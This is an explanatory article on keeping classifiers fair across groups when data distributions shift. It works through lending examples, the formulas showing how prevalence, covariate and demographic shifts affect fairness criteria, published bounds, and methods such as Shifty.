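# Keeping Classifiers Fair Across Groups When the Data Change

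## Group fairness and the ways data change

A classifier is a model that uses patterns in past cases to sort new ones into two classes. A bank might use one to separate loan applicants who will probably repay from those who probably will not. Group fairness requires the model's decisions, or its mistakes, to be spread evenly across groups that differ in a sensitive attribute such as sex, race or age. Developers check for group fairness on source data, the records they used to train and test the model. They then apply the model to target data, which may come from a different region, year or mix of people. Any difference between the source and target distributions is called a distribution shift, or drift if it develops over time.

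A change in the data can make a fair model unfair even if the model itself stays the same. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a disease-prediction model that is fair in one hospital but unfair in another that serves a different community. Whether this happens depends on which fairness criterion the developers chose and which part of the data changed.

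### Four rates and four criteria

Suppose a lender tests its classifier on 200 past applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B, and knows which would repay. A positive label means the applicant would repay, and a positive prediction means the lender approves the loan.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Would repay, approved | 48 | 24 |
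| Would default | 40 | 70 |
| Would default, approved | 8 | 14 |
| All approved | 56 | 38 |

A group's prevalence is its share of positive labels, which is 0.60 in group A and 0.30 in group B. Four other rates describe what the classifier does. G denotes the group, Y the true label and Ŷ the prediction, with 1 for positive.

- The acceptance rate, P(Ŷ = 1 given G), is the share of the whole group that gets a loan.
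- The true positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 1, G), is the share of repayers who get one.
- The false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 0, G), is the share of defaulters who get one.
- The positive predictive value, P(Y = 1 given Ŷ = 1, G), is the share of approved applicants who repay.

Each fairness criterion demands that one or two of these rates be equal across groups. The fairness gap is the difference that remains.

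| Criterion | Rate that must be equal | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Acceptance rate | 56/100 = 0.56 | 38/100 = 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate | 48/60 = 0.80 | 24/30 = 0.80 | 0 |
| Equalized odds | True positive rate, and also false positive rate | 0.80 and 8/40 = 0.20 | 0.80 and 14/70 = 0.20 | 0 and 0 |
| Predictive parity | Positive predictive value | 48/56 = 0.86 | 24/38 = 0.63 | 0.23 |

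The same 200 decisions are therefore fair by two criteria and unfair by the other two. When error rates are equal, the group with fewer repayers must have a larger share of defaulters among its approved applicants. In group B, 14 of the 38 approved applicants default, compared with 8 of 56 in group A. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that when prevalence differs between groups, a classifier that satisfies predictive parity must have unequal false positive or false negative rates. The paper's example was COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. It satisfied predictive parity at high-risk cut-offs of 4 and above, but its error rates differed by race.

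Barrainkua and colleagues note that a model could satisfy demographic parity by approving applicants from the disadvantaged group at random, regardless of who would repay. Equal opportunity and equalized odds prevent this by using the true label, but they rely on the recorded labels being unbiased.

The choice of fairness criterion also affects a lender's profit. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced equalized odds and equal opportunity and compared the criteria on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. In one setting, a single race-blind cut-off kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Predictive parity can also lower accuracy. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) reports that, on credit-score statistics, the most accurate unconstrained classifier had a positive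 predictive value of 0.91 for white borrowers and 0.79 for black borrowers. Bringing both to 0.91 and equalizing the share of good borrowers among those refused lowered accuracy from 0.882 to 0.868. That share rose from 0.20 for white borrowers and 0.13 for black borrowers to 0.23 for both.

### Where a fairness constraint acts

A fairness constraint limits the fairness gap, for example by requiring that acceptance rates differ by at most 0.05. Developers can impose it at three points.

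Pre-processing changes the training data by relabeling some records, giving some more weight than others, or re-encoding the inputs so that they reveal little about group membership. In-processing changes how the model is trained, either by adding a penalty for unfairness to the error that training minimizes or by ruling out any model whose gap exceeds the limit. Post-processing leaves the model alone and alters its decisions, usually by applying a separate cut-off score to each group.

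In the lending example, post-processing could reach demographic parity by lowering group B's cut-off until 56 of its applicants get loans. Only 6 group B applicants who would repay still lack a loan, so at least 12 of the 18 new loans go to people who will default. The group's false positive rate rises from 0.20 to at least 0.37, and equalized odds no longer holds. Separate cut-offs also require the lender to know each applicant's group when deciding. *From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) cites European data protection rules and US employment law as reasons a classifier may have to do without that information.

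The constraint ordinarily uses rates from the source data, regardless of the stage at which it is applied. A cut-off that equalizes approval rates across groups for last year's applicants may therefore not do so for next year's.

### Which part of the data changes

A record has inputs X (income, employment, past debts), a group G and a label Y. Their joint distribution can be factored in more than one way, including P(G) × P(Y given G) × P(X given Y, G) and P(X, G) × P(Y given X, G). Each type of shift is defined by which factors change and which stay the same.

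| Type | What changes | What stays | Lending example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each input is, P(X) | The chance of each label for given inputs, P(Y given X, G) | More applicants are self-employed, but a self-employed person with a given file repays as often as before |
| Prevalence shift | The share of positives in a group, P(Y given G) | The inputs typical of each label in that group, P(X given Y, G) | A factory closes and group B's repayers fall from 30 to 20 in 100, while repayers and defaulters each have the same kinds of file as before |
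| Demographic shift | The proportions of the groups, P(G) | Each group's own data, P(X, Y given G) | A new branch raises group B from 50% to 70% of applicants, all much like earlier ones |
| Concept drift | The relation between inputs and label, P(Y given X, G) | Possibly the inputs, P(X, G) | Interest rates rise and people with the same files default more often |

The column for what stays the same matters as much as the column for what changes. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024), a later survey, defines each type of shift only by what changes, so one event can fit several types. When the factory closes, the mix of files also changes, because defaulters' files differ from repayers' files, and the chance of repayment for a given file falls. A bank could call this a covariate shift, a prevalence shift or concept drift, and each description would lead it to a different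 repair. Only the claim that repayers' files and defaulters' files each look as they did before identifies the event as a prevalence shift.

Names vary between papers. Prevalence shift is often called label shift or prior probability shift. The standard assumption is that, in the population as a whole, P(X given Y) stays fixed while P(Y) changes. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, apply this assumption within each group, so prevalence can rise in one group and stay the same in another. They consider it most plausible when the shift comes from a change in baseline risk or exposure, as when a disease spreads faster in one population. The 2024 survey adds "dependence shift", a change in the correlation between label and group. This includes cases where prevalence diverges between groups while each group's share of the population stays the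 same. Papers on data streams often use "concept drift" for any change.

Barrainkua and colleagues judge that most shifts outside experiments are compound, combining several types at once. A recession, for example, can change who applies for loans, how many applicants would repay, and how likely an applicant with a given file is to repay.

### How large a shift is

Drift magnitude measures how far two distributions differ. The simplest measure is the change in prevalence for each group, π(target) − π(source), where π is the share of positive labels. For group B after the factory closure, it is 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10. This measure is easy to read, but it does not detect changes in the inputs alone.

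The Jensen-Shannon distance compares whole distributions. Suppose that low, middle and high earners make up shares P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) of the source applicants and Q = (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) of the target applicants. The calculation starts from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), which averages the log-ratio of the two shares over the bands. This quantity changes when P and Q trade places, and it becomes infinite if a band that P occupies is empty in Q. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

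JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

The square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence is the Jensen-Shannon distance. In the example, the divergence is 0.030 and the distance is 0.17. With natural logarithms, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69, so the distance cannot exceed about 0.83.

Banks more often monitor the Population Stability Index, Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) log(pᵢ/qᵢ), the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences in both directions. Sudjianto and Burakov (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling*, give 0.10 as the customary level above which a lender should recalibrate its model; in the income example the index is 0.24. The index has no upper limit and can become very large when a band is nearly empty. Because of this sensitivity, Sudjianto and Burakov prefer it for raising alarms, but they use the Jensen-Shannon measure by preference for comparisons across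 protected groups.

Neither of these measures takes account of how far people have moved. The Wasserstein distance does. It treats one distribution as a pile of earth and asks for the cheapest way to reshape it into the other:

W(P, Q) = (minimum over transport plans of the average of c(z, z′)^q)^(1/q).

Here a transport plan pairs each portion of P's probability mass with a location in Q, c(z, z′) is the cost of moving a record from z to z′, and q is usually 1 or 2. Number the income bands 1, 2 and 3 and take q = 1. The lowest-cost plan moves 0.2 of the population two bands up, at a cost of 0.4. If the same people moved only from low to middle, the cost would halve to 0.2, while the Jensen-Shannon distance would barely change, from 0.17 to 0.16. Ehyaei and colleagues choose the Wasserstein distance because it is sensitive to geometry in this way and remains informative when source and target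 records do not overlap.

The measure's value depends on the cost the analyst picks. Ehyaei and colleagues set an infinite cost on moving a record to another group or label. Every distribution at a finite distance then has the same group proportions and prevalence as the source, so the measure does not cover demographic or prevalence shift.

Distances computed on inputs alone also fail to detect concept drift, a change in the link between inputs and label. Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, compared ten measures on 202 pairs of datasets, scoring each by how reliably it ranked pairs with concept drift above pairs with covariate shift only. A perfect ranking scores 1.0 and guessing scores 0.5. A Wasserstein distance on the inputs scored 0.0 because it gave the higher value to the covariate pair every time. Oda instead trains two models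 to guess which dataset a record came from, one using the inputs and the other using both inputs and label. The more the second model outperforms the first, the greater the concept drift. If Z is the dataset, X the inputs, Y the label, and I mutual information, then I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y | X). The first term on the right is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of inputs, and the second measures concept drift.

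This measure and a nearest-neighbour estimate of the same quantity both scored 1.0. However, the measure requires labels from the target, and a low reading is inconclusive when the two sets of inputs hardly overlap.

It is also hard to tell from the size of a drift whether fairness will improve or worsen. In the lending example, a group's acceptance rate is the average of its true and false positive rates, weighted by the shares of repayers and non-repayers in the group. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of repayers would therefore widen the acceptance gap if it happened in group A and narrow it if it happened in group B.

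### Protection set in advance and correction by measurement

Barrainkua and colleagues divide methods by what the developer knows about the target. Robust methods are for a developer who knows nothing about it and wants a model that will work wherever it is used. Adaptive methods need a sample of target data, partial knowledge of the target distribution, or a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence one another and which are likely to change. The sample may lack labels or group membership, and the sensitive attribute may differ between the training data and the target, for example sex in one and race in the other. These possibilities combine into eight situations. In 2022 the survey found no method for three of them, all cases in which the target data did not record group membership.

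Most robust methods work through an uncertainty set, a collection of distributions that the target might follow. Training minimizes the worst-case error over the set, subject to a limit on the worst-case fairness gap. Ehyaei and colleagues, for instance, use all distributions within a Wasserstein distance δ of the source data. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) instead guards against changes in group proportions. A set that is too small may exclude the real target, while one that is too large reduces accuracy by accounting for populations that never appear.

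Asiaee and Aryan's method is an example of the adaptive approach. It estimates each group's new prevalence from unlabelled target records, corrects the model's scores to match, and picks new cut-offs that restore demographic parity. A small estimated change leads to a small correction. The correction depends on the accuracy of the estimate and assumes that the shift is a prevalence shift.

Methods can also be divided by how they set their correction. In fixed-level methods, the developer chooses the amount or range of shift before deployment, while drift-adaptive methods estimate the shift from new data and size the correction to the estimate. This division mostly matches the one Barrainkua and colleagues use between robust and adaptive methods, but there are exceptions. They class a method by Giguere and colleagues as adaptive, but it is fixed-level because it relies on known limits on the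 target's group proportions that are set before the model goes into use. They class a method by Biswas and Mukherjee as robust, but it is drift-adaptive because it estimates each group's prevalence in the target data and then selects a classifier trained at a similar prevalence.

Methods that respond to new data also differ in what triggers them. Some act on measured drift, such as a change in estimated prevalence or, less directly, a fall in accuracy. A correction based on prevalence can start before anyone knows who has repaid, but drift may trigger a response when fairness has not worsened. For example, a new branch that brings in more people from group B does not change either group's acceptance rate. Other methods act on measured unfairness. Barrainkua and colleagues describe a method by Iosifidis, Tran and Ntoutsi that checks each arriving batch and relabels or reweights its records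 if the fairness gap exceeds a threshold. The fairness gap is the quantity that matters, but estimates of it from small batches are noisy. In the lending example, group B's true positive rate is estimated from 30 people. If the underlying rate were 0.80 in both groups, chance alone would produce a gap of 0.09 or more about one time in three.

Iosifidis and Ntoutsi later tracked the cumulative gap instead, which also detects discrimination too slight to show in any single batch. Zhang and colleagues used a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, and updated it when either accuracy fell or unfairness rose. These stream methods need true labels soon after each prediction, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a loan was repaid.

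## How a shift changes the fairness gap of an unchanged classifier

A lender that must wait years for repayment records can still work out in advance how some shifts will affect fairness. If the model and its cut-offs stay the same, only a change in the data can change the fairness gap. The clearest results are for prevalence shift. Asiaee and Aryan derive exact formulas for its effect on each fairness criterion, using only each group's true positive rate (TPR), false positive rate (FPR) and prevalence before and after the shift.

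### Error rates under prevalence shift

A prevalence shift leaves P(X given Y, G) unchanged, so repayers' files still look like those of earlier repayers, and defaulters' files like those of earlier defaulters. Suppose the lender's model turns each file into a score and approves everyone in a group whose score reaches that group's cut-off, t. The group's true positive rate is

TPR = P(score ≥ t given Y = 1, G).

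Within a group, the score depends only on the file, so the TPR depends only on the mix of files among the group's repayers. That mix is the same in source and target, so the TPR is too. The FPR is also the same in both, by the same argument with Y = 0 in place of Y = 1.

Both rates stay the same in every group at any cut-off, so any gap in equal opportunity or equalized odds stays the same size, including a gap of zero. This holds even if the groups' shares of the population change at the same time.

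In the lending example, a factory closure cut group B's repayers from 30 to 20 in 100. The classifier still approves 80% of repayers, which is now 16 people, and 20% of defaulters, which is also 16 people. Equalized odds still holds, but half of the group's approved applicants now default, up from 37%, and its acceptance rate has dropped from 38% to 32%.

### Acceptance rates and demographic parity

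A group's acceptance rate combines the approvals of its positives and its negatives:

acceptance rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR = FPR + π × (TPR − FPR),

where π is the group's prevalence. With TPR and FPR fixed, the acceptance rate is a straight line in π, with slope TPR − FPR. The slope measures how well the classifier separates positives from negatives. It is 0 for a classifier that approves people at random and 1 for a perfect one.

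For example, a lender's classifier might have a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in both groups, with a prevalence of 0.4 in each. Each group's acceptance rate is then 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44, so demographic parity holds. If prevalence rises to 0.6 in group A only, that group's acceptance rate becomes 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, while group B's remains 0.44. The demographic parity gap is now 0.12, although the lender has not changed the classifier and equalized odds still holds.

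Writing D for TPR − FPR, the general formula for two groups is

acceptance rate of A − acceptance rate of B = π(A) × D(A) − π(B) × D(B) + FPR(A) − FPR(B).

The two false positive rates do not change, so only changes in prevalence can change the gap. If D is the same in both groups, equal rises in prevalence cancel, so even a large drift can leave parity intact. In experiments with standard fairness algorithms, unfairness also did not rise steadily with the size of the drift.

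Asiaee and Aryan suggest using the formula to forecast the parity gap. A lender can estimate each group's new prevalence from unlabelled applications, put these estimates and the old error rates into the formula, and calculate the gap before any new loan falls due. Their method for resetting the cut-offs starts from the same estimates.

When prevalence differs between the groups, restoring demographic parity forces errors that no choice of cut-offs can avoid. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) uses an earlier result that limits how accurate a classifier can be if it satisfies demographic parity. If the classifier accepts a share a of both groups, it must misclassify at least |a − π| of the people in a group with prevalence π, because it accepts too many or too few people by that amount. The error rates of the two groups therefore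 add up to at least |π(A) − π(B)|. With prevalences of 0.6 and 0.4, the sum is at least 0.20, even if the lender knows exactly who will repay.

### Predictive value

By Bayes' rule, the positive predictive value (PPV) depends on prevalence and the two error rates:

PPV = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

Prevalence appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the PPV follows a curve. For the classifier with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2:

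| Prevalence | Acceptance rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.94 |

Each 0.2 increase in prevalence raises the acceptance rate by 0.12, but successive increases raise the PPV by 0.23, 0.13 and 0.08. A small change in prevalence can therefore create a large gap in predictive parity when positives are rare, as in screening for an uncommon disease.

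The relation is simpler in terms of odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = π / (1 − π) × TPR / FPR.

Under prevalence shift, a group's TPR/FPR, which doctors call the positive likelihood ratio, stays constant. So if the odds of being positive double in a group, the odds that an approved person in that group is positive also double.

### Why parity rarely holds at two sets of prevalences

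Asiaee and Aryan also prove that a useful classifier can satisfy demographic parity both before and after a prevalence shift only in a special case. Let π be the prevalences before the shift and π′ those after it. Parity before the shift means that

FPR(A) + π(A) × D(A) = FPR(B) + π(B) × D(B).

Parity after the shift means that

FPR(A) + π′(A) × D(A) = FPR(B) + π′(B) × D(B).

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes the false positive rates:

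(π′(A) − π(A)) × D(A) = (π′(B) − π(B)) × D(B).

If the classifier is useless in both groups, both values of D are zero and the equation always holds. If it is useful in both groups, a change in only one group's prevalence makes one side zero and leaves the other nonzero, so parity fails. If both prevalences change, parity survives only when

(π′(A) − π(A)) / (π′(B) − π(B)) = D(B) / D(A).

If a classifier separates positives from negatives equally well in both groups, its fairness gap stays the same only when both prevalences move by the same number of percentage points. If this separation, D, is 0.6 in group A and 0.3 in group B, group B's prevalence must move twice as far as group A's, in the same direction.

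Asiaee and Aryan's further remark that parity survives if both prevalences change in the same proportion does not follow from their equation. Suppose group A has a prevalence of 0.4, a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, and group B has a prevalence of 0.2, a TPR of 0.92 and an FPR of 0.32. Both acceptance rates are 0.44. If both prevalences rise by half, to 0.6 and 0.3, the acceptance rates become 0.56 and 0.50. If both rise by 20 percentage points instead, to 0.6 and 0.4, both acceptance rates are 0.56 and parity holds.

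An exact match is unlikely in real data, but fairness constraints usually allow some gap. If D is 0.6 in both groups and the parity gap starts at zero, the two prevalences can drift apart by about 8 percentage points before the gap exceeds a limit of 0.05.

The paper includes a similar theorem for predictive parity. Suppose a classifier satisfies predictive parity before the shift and makes some false positive errors in each group. By the odds formula, it satisfies predictive parity afterwards only if the odds of being positive change by the same factor in both groups. For example, the odds double in both groups if prevalence rises from 1/2 to 2/3 in one and from 1/5 to 1/3 in the other.

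### Checks on simulated and resampled data

Asiaee and Aryan tested the formulas on artificial data with two inputs per record. They drew the records for each label in each group from a fixed bell-shaped distribution and changed only the prevalences. The two groups' prevalences were 0.3 and 0.5 in the source data and ranged from 0.1 and 0.7 to 0.7 and 0.1 in the target data. The equalized-odds gap, here the sum of the gaps in TPR and FPR, stayed near 0.03 at every level of shift. The parity gap was near zero when the two prevalences matched and exceeded 0.2 at the largest shift. Forecasts based on source error rates closely matched the measured gaps in acceptance and predictive value.

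Parikh and colleagues found the same pattern in real tabular data. They trained models to re-encode each record so that the encoding revealed little about group membership. One version matched the encodings across whole groups, which equalizes acceptance rates. Another matched them only among people with the same label, which equalizes error rates. The groups had equal prevalences in the training data. For the most extreme test, they removed 75% of the positive records from the group with the lower prevalence.

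| Model | Gap measured | At equal prevalences | At the largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched across whole groups | Demographic parity | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Matched within each label | Equalized odds | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Matched within each label | Demographic parity | 0.01 | 0.32 |

Both experiments kept the distribution of inputs for each label fixed by design. They confirm that the formulas work with finite samples and imperfect models, but they do not test whether this distribution stays the same when prevalence changes in the real world.

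Parikh and colleagues point out that developers also commonly create a prevalence shift themselves when they add or remove records to balance the classes in a dataset. A parity gap measured on a balanced test set can therefore differ from the gap among actual applicants, even if the population hasn't changed.

### Bounds for a shift of limited size

Before deployment, a lender may not know the new prevalences but may know that neither is likely to move by more than some amount. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, calculate how large a fixed classifier's fairness gap could become under such a limit. They assume the worst target distribution within the limit.

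Their bound for demographic parity assumes a prevalence shift within each group, with each prevalence moving by at most a known limit L. For two groups, it is

parity gap in target ≤ parity gap in source + L(A) × |D(A)| + L(B) × |D(B)|.

This follows from the acceptance-rate formula, because if prevalence moves by at most L, the acceptance rate moves by at most L × |D|. The gap grows most when the two acceptance rates move in opposite directions, so the bound adds the two movements. With more than two groups, Chen and colleagues sum the gaps between all pairs. They multiply each group's term by the number of other groups, because the group appears in that many pairs.

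The bound depends on the size of each group's change but not its direction. For the classifier with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, with both prevalences at 0.4 and a limit of 0.2 for each group, the bound is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.24 in every row below.

| Change in prevalence | Acceptance rate, A | Acceptance rate, B | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rises by 0.2, B falls by 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
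| A rises by 0.2, B stays the same | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Both rise by 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues saw this pattern in a simulation where the share of qualified people in each group changed over time in response to the classifier's decisions. The bound was close to the simulated gap when the groups' acceptance rates moved in opposite directions, and too high when they moved together.

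The bound also rises with D, so a more accurate classifier has a weaker guarantee. With a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05, the bound in the example would be 0.36. Chen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and the guarantee that fairness will transfer.

They derive a separate parity bound for covariate shift, in which only the frequencies of the inputs change. Let ω be the frequency of an input in the target divided by its frequency in the source, and let β be the group's acceptance rate in the source. The acceptance rate then moves by at most

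√(β × (1 − β) × variance of ω).

As with prevalence shift, the bound on the gap adds the terms for the two groups to the source gap.

Suppose one group's shares of low, middle and high earners change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the lender approves only middle and high earners. The group's acceptance rate rises from 0.5 to 0.7, a change of 0.20. The values of ω for the three bands are 0.6, 1 and 2, with a variance of 0.28, so the formula allows a change of up to 0.26. This limit is higher than the actual change because the formula uses only the overall spread of ω, not which bands the lender approves.

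### The census test

Chen and colleagues compared their bounds with changes in data from the American Community Survey, an annual US Census Bureau survey. The task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with women and men as the groups. For each state, they trained a linear model on 2014 data and used it unchanged on 2018 data, trying many combinations of cut-offs for the two groups.

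They first used a statistical test to judge which assumption came closest to holding. For changes over time within a state, the shift score was 0.1 for the income label and below 0.01 for every input, so they applied the prevalence-shift bound. For differences between states, the score was about 0.0001 for the label and 0.26 for race, so they applied the covariate-shift bound.

For shifts over time, the bound overestimated the change in the parity gap but stayed within the same order of magnitude. That is loose for a practical decision, because a bound several times too high could lead a lender to reject a classifier whose gap would have stayed below 0.05. For models moved between states, the parity bound was useful only at some cut-offs.

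In the survey data, the gap can also be stable over time. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) introduced the income task that Chen and colleagues used. Ding and colleagues trained models on nationwide data from 2014 and tested them on each year to 2018, measuring demographic parity between racial groups. Accuracy fell slightly, but the parity gap stayed almost constant, both for ordinary models and for models adjusted to satisfy parity. When they tested models trained on one state in another, however, the gap varied unpredictably, and a model that satisfied parity in the first state could violate it elsewhere.

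The paper leaves open why the gap was steadier over time than across states. Based on the acceptance-rate formula, one possibility is that the changes over time were similar across groups. With the income cut-off fixed at $50,000, general wage growth would raise prevalence in every group, and similar rises would largely cancel in the gap between two groups. A bound based only on the size of each rise would still count both groups' rises in full.

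Neither bound covers a shift in which both prevalence and inputs change. Chen and colleagues note that adding the two bounds together would require information about an intermediate distribution, in which only one of the changes has happened. Barrainkua and colleagues judge most real shifts to be compound, so this is a serious limit in practice.

### When the inputs typical of a label change

Prevalence shift preserves equalized odds only because the distribution of features within each class, positive or negative, stays the same. In the income example, this condition fails when the group's income mix changes. Suppose that 20% of low earners, 50% of middle earners and 80% of high earners repay, both before and after the change, and that the lender still approves middle and high earners.

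| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Acceptance rate | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| True positive rate | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| False positive rate | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.62 | 0.67 |

High earners now make up 60% of the group's repayers, up from 39%, so a typical repayer is easier to recognize. If equalized odds held at first and the other group's data stay the same, the groups now differ by 0.13 in TPR and 0.17 in FPR. A lender that noticed only the rise in prevalence and assumed a prevalence shift would expect no gap in either rate and would forecast an acceptance rate of 0.55 instead of the actual 0.70.

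Concept drift has a different effect if the inputs stay the same. Suppose the income mix is the original one, but higher interest rates cut the chance of repayment by 10 percentage points in every income band. The lender sees the same files and makes the same decisions, so the acceptance rate stays at 0.50, and monitoring it would not reveal the drift or its effects. The PPV drops from 0.62 to 0.52, and the TPR rises from 0.76 to 0.84 because the remaining repayers are more concentrated in the approved bands.

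The following table summarizes how each type of shift affects the rates within a group when the classifier stays the same.

| Shift | Acceptance rate | True and false positive rates | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence shift | Changes in a straight line with prevalence | Stay the same | Changes along a curve |
| Demographic shift | Stays the same | Stay the same | Stays the same |
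| Covariate shift | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Concept drift with unchanged inputs | Stays the same | Can change | Can change |

Medical researchers have long known that error rates can change along with prevalence. They call the TPR sensitivity and 1 − FPR specificity. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that many diseases are defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale, such as blood glucose. Tests measure the underlying trait with some error, so they misclassify people near the cut-off most often. If the whole population becomes healthier, prevalence falls and a larger share of the remaining patients are borderline. In a simulation of this kind, sensitivity fell and specificity rose as prevalence fell, and each varied by about 30 percentage points over the range tested.

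The same could happen in lending. If a recession weakens the finances of everyone in group B, those who still repay may do so by a narrower margin, and their files may look more like those of defaulters. The model would then reject more of them, which would lower the TPR in that group alone and violate equalized odds, even though the shift looked like a simple drop in prevalence.

Real tests also vary in this way. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite an exercise test for coronary artery disease with a positive likelihood ratio of 3.8 in patients with higher blood pressure and 17.0 in those with lower blood pressure. They also cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. In the pooled results, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each one-point rise in prevalence. At that rate, a 20-point rise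 in one group's prevalence would accompany a rise of 2 to 10 points in its FPR, which could push the equalized-odds gap past a limit of 0.05. These figures come from comparisons between studies, so they may partly reflect other differences in patients or methods.

Forecasts of predictive value depend on the same error rates. In a hypothetical example from Usher-Smith and colleagues, a doctor considers a test for bacterial infection in a population where 10% of patients are infected. In a study comparing infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with controls from its orthopaedic clinic, the test's sensitivity and specificity are both 97%, which implies a PPV of 78%. In a study of the general population, they are 72% and 92%, which implies a PPV of 50%. Both calculations use the correct prevalence and formula, but the hospital study's error rates do not apply to ordinary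 patients.

A classifier can also change the outcomes it predicts. A hospital might use a model to find high-risk patients and treat them so that fewer fall ill. Some correct predictions would then look like false positives. The size of this effect could differ between groups if one group receives better treatment. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) shows that criteria based on observed outcomes, such as equalized odds, can fail for this reason even when the model is used in the population it was trained on. It favors criteria based on counterfactual outcomes, meaning what would have happened to each person under a specified decision, such as no treatment.

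## Guarantees for a stated range of group proportions

A demographic shift in the protected attribute, such as a rise in women's share of applicants, leaves the fairness gap unchanged. The gap can change if the shift is in a second attribute, such as region, and the classifier accepts one group at different rates in different regions.

Suppose two regions each supply half of a lender's applicants, and half of the applicants in each region are women. Region 2 then grows to 80% of applicants, while the applicants within each region still resemble the earlier ones.

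| Acceptance rate | Region 1 | Region 2 | Overall, region 2 at 50% | Overall, region 2 at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Men | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gap | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

In the source data, women's higher acceptance rate in region 1 partly offset their lower rate in region 2. When 80% of women apply in region 2, the offset shrinks and the gap almost triples. A lender that limits the gap to 0.10 would have approved this classifier on the source data, but the gap would have exceeded the limit in use.

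*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) introduces Shifty, a family of algorithms for such cases. Shifty distinguishes the fairness attribute, which defines the groups to compare (sex in the example), from the demographic attribute, whose proportions may change (region in the example). As a fixed-level method, Shifty needs no target data, but the developer must state the new regional proportions, or a range for them, before training. It assumes a pure demographic shift across regions.

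### How Shifty tests a classifier

The developer supplies training records, a fairness limit, the group proportions to guard against and an acceptable risk of failure, δ (for example, 0.05). Shifty splits the records into two parts, and Giguere and colleagues used equal halves.

Shifty trains a candidate classifier on the first part. Any training procedure will do, because the guarantee comes from a later test. But a procedure that optimizes only for accuracy may keep producing candidates that fail the test, so Giguere and colleagues add a penalty for candidates that look unfair under the new proportions.

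Shifty keeps the second part of the data for the test. If it used the same records for training and testing, it could choose a classifier that looks fair only because of chance features of those records, and the test would underestimate the classifier's unfairness. Putting more records in the first part gives a better candidate but leaves fewer for the test, which makes the test harder to pass.

The test starts by reweighting the records to match the new proportions. For each group G, a record from region r receives the weight

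weight(r) = P(region r given G, in target) / P(region r given G, in source).

In the example, women in region 1 get a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and women in region 2 get 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The weighted acceptance rate for women is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 1.6 = 0.36, which is the rate they will have in the target. Shifty can calculate this without any target records.

A developer will more often know the new regional proportions among all applicants than among women. Shifty uses Bayes' rule to calculate the proportions among women from those among all applicants. If women made up 50% of applicants in region 1 and 25% in region 2, and region 2 supplied 80% of all applicants, then the proportion of female applicants who were from region 2 would be 0.25 × 0.8 / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 67%.

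The weighted rate is only an estimate, so Shifty adds a margin for chance, taken from Student's t-test. For n records whose weighted values have mean m and standard deviation σ, the upper bound is

U = m + k × σ/√n,

where k depends on δ and n. For δ = 0.05 and a large sample, k is about 1.65. This version suits a limit on a single rate, such as a false positive rate of at most 0.20 for women.

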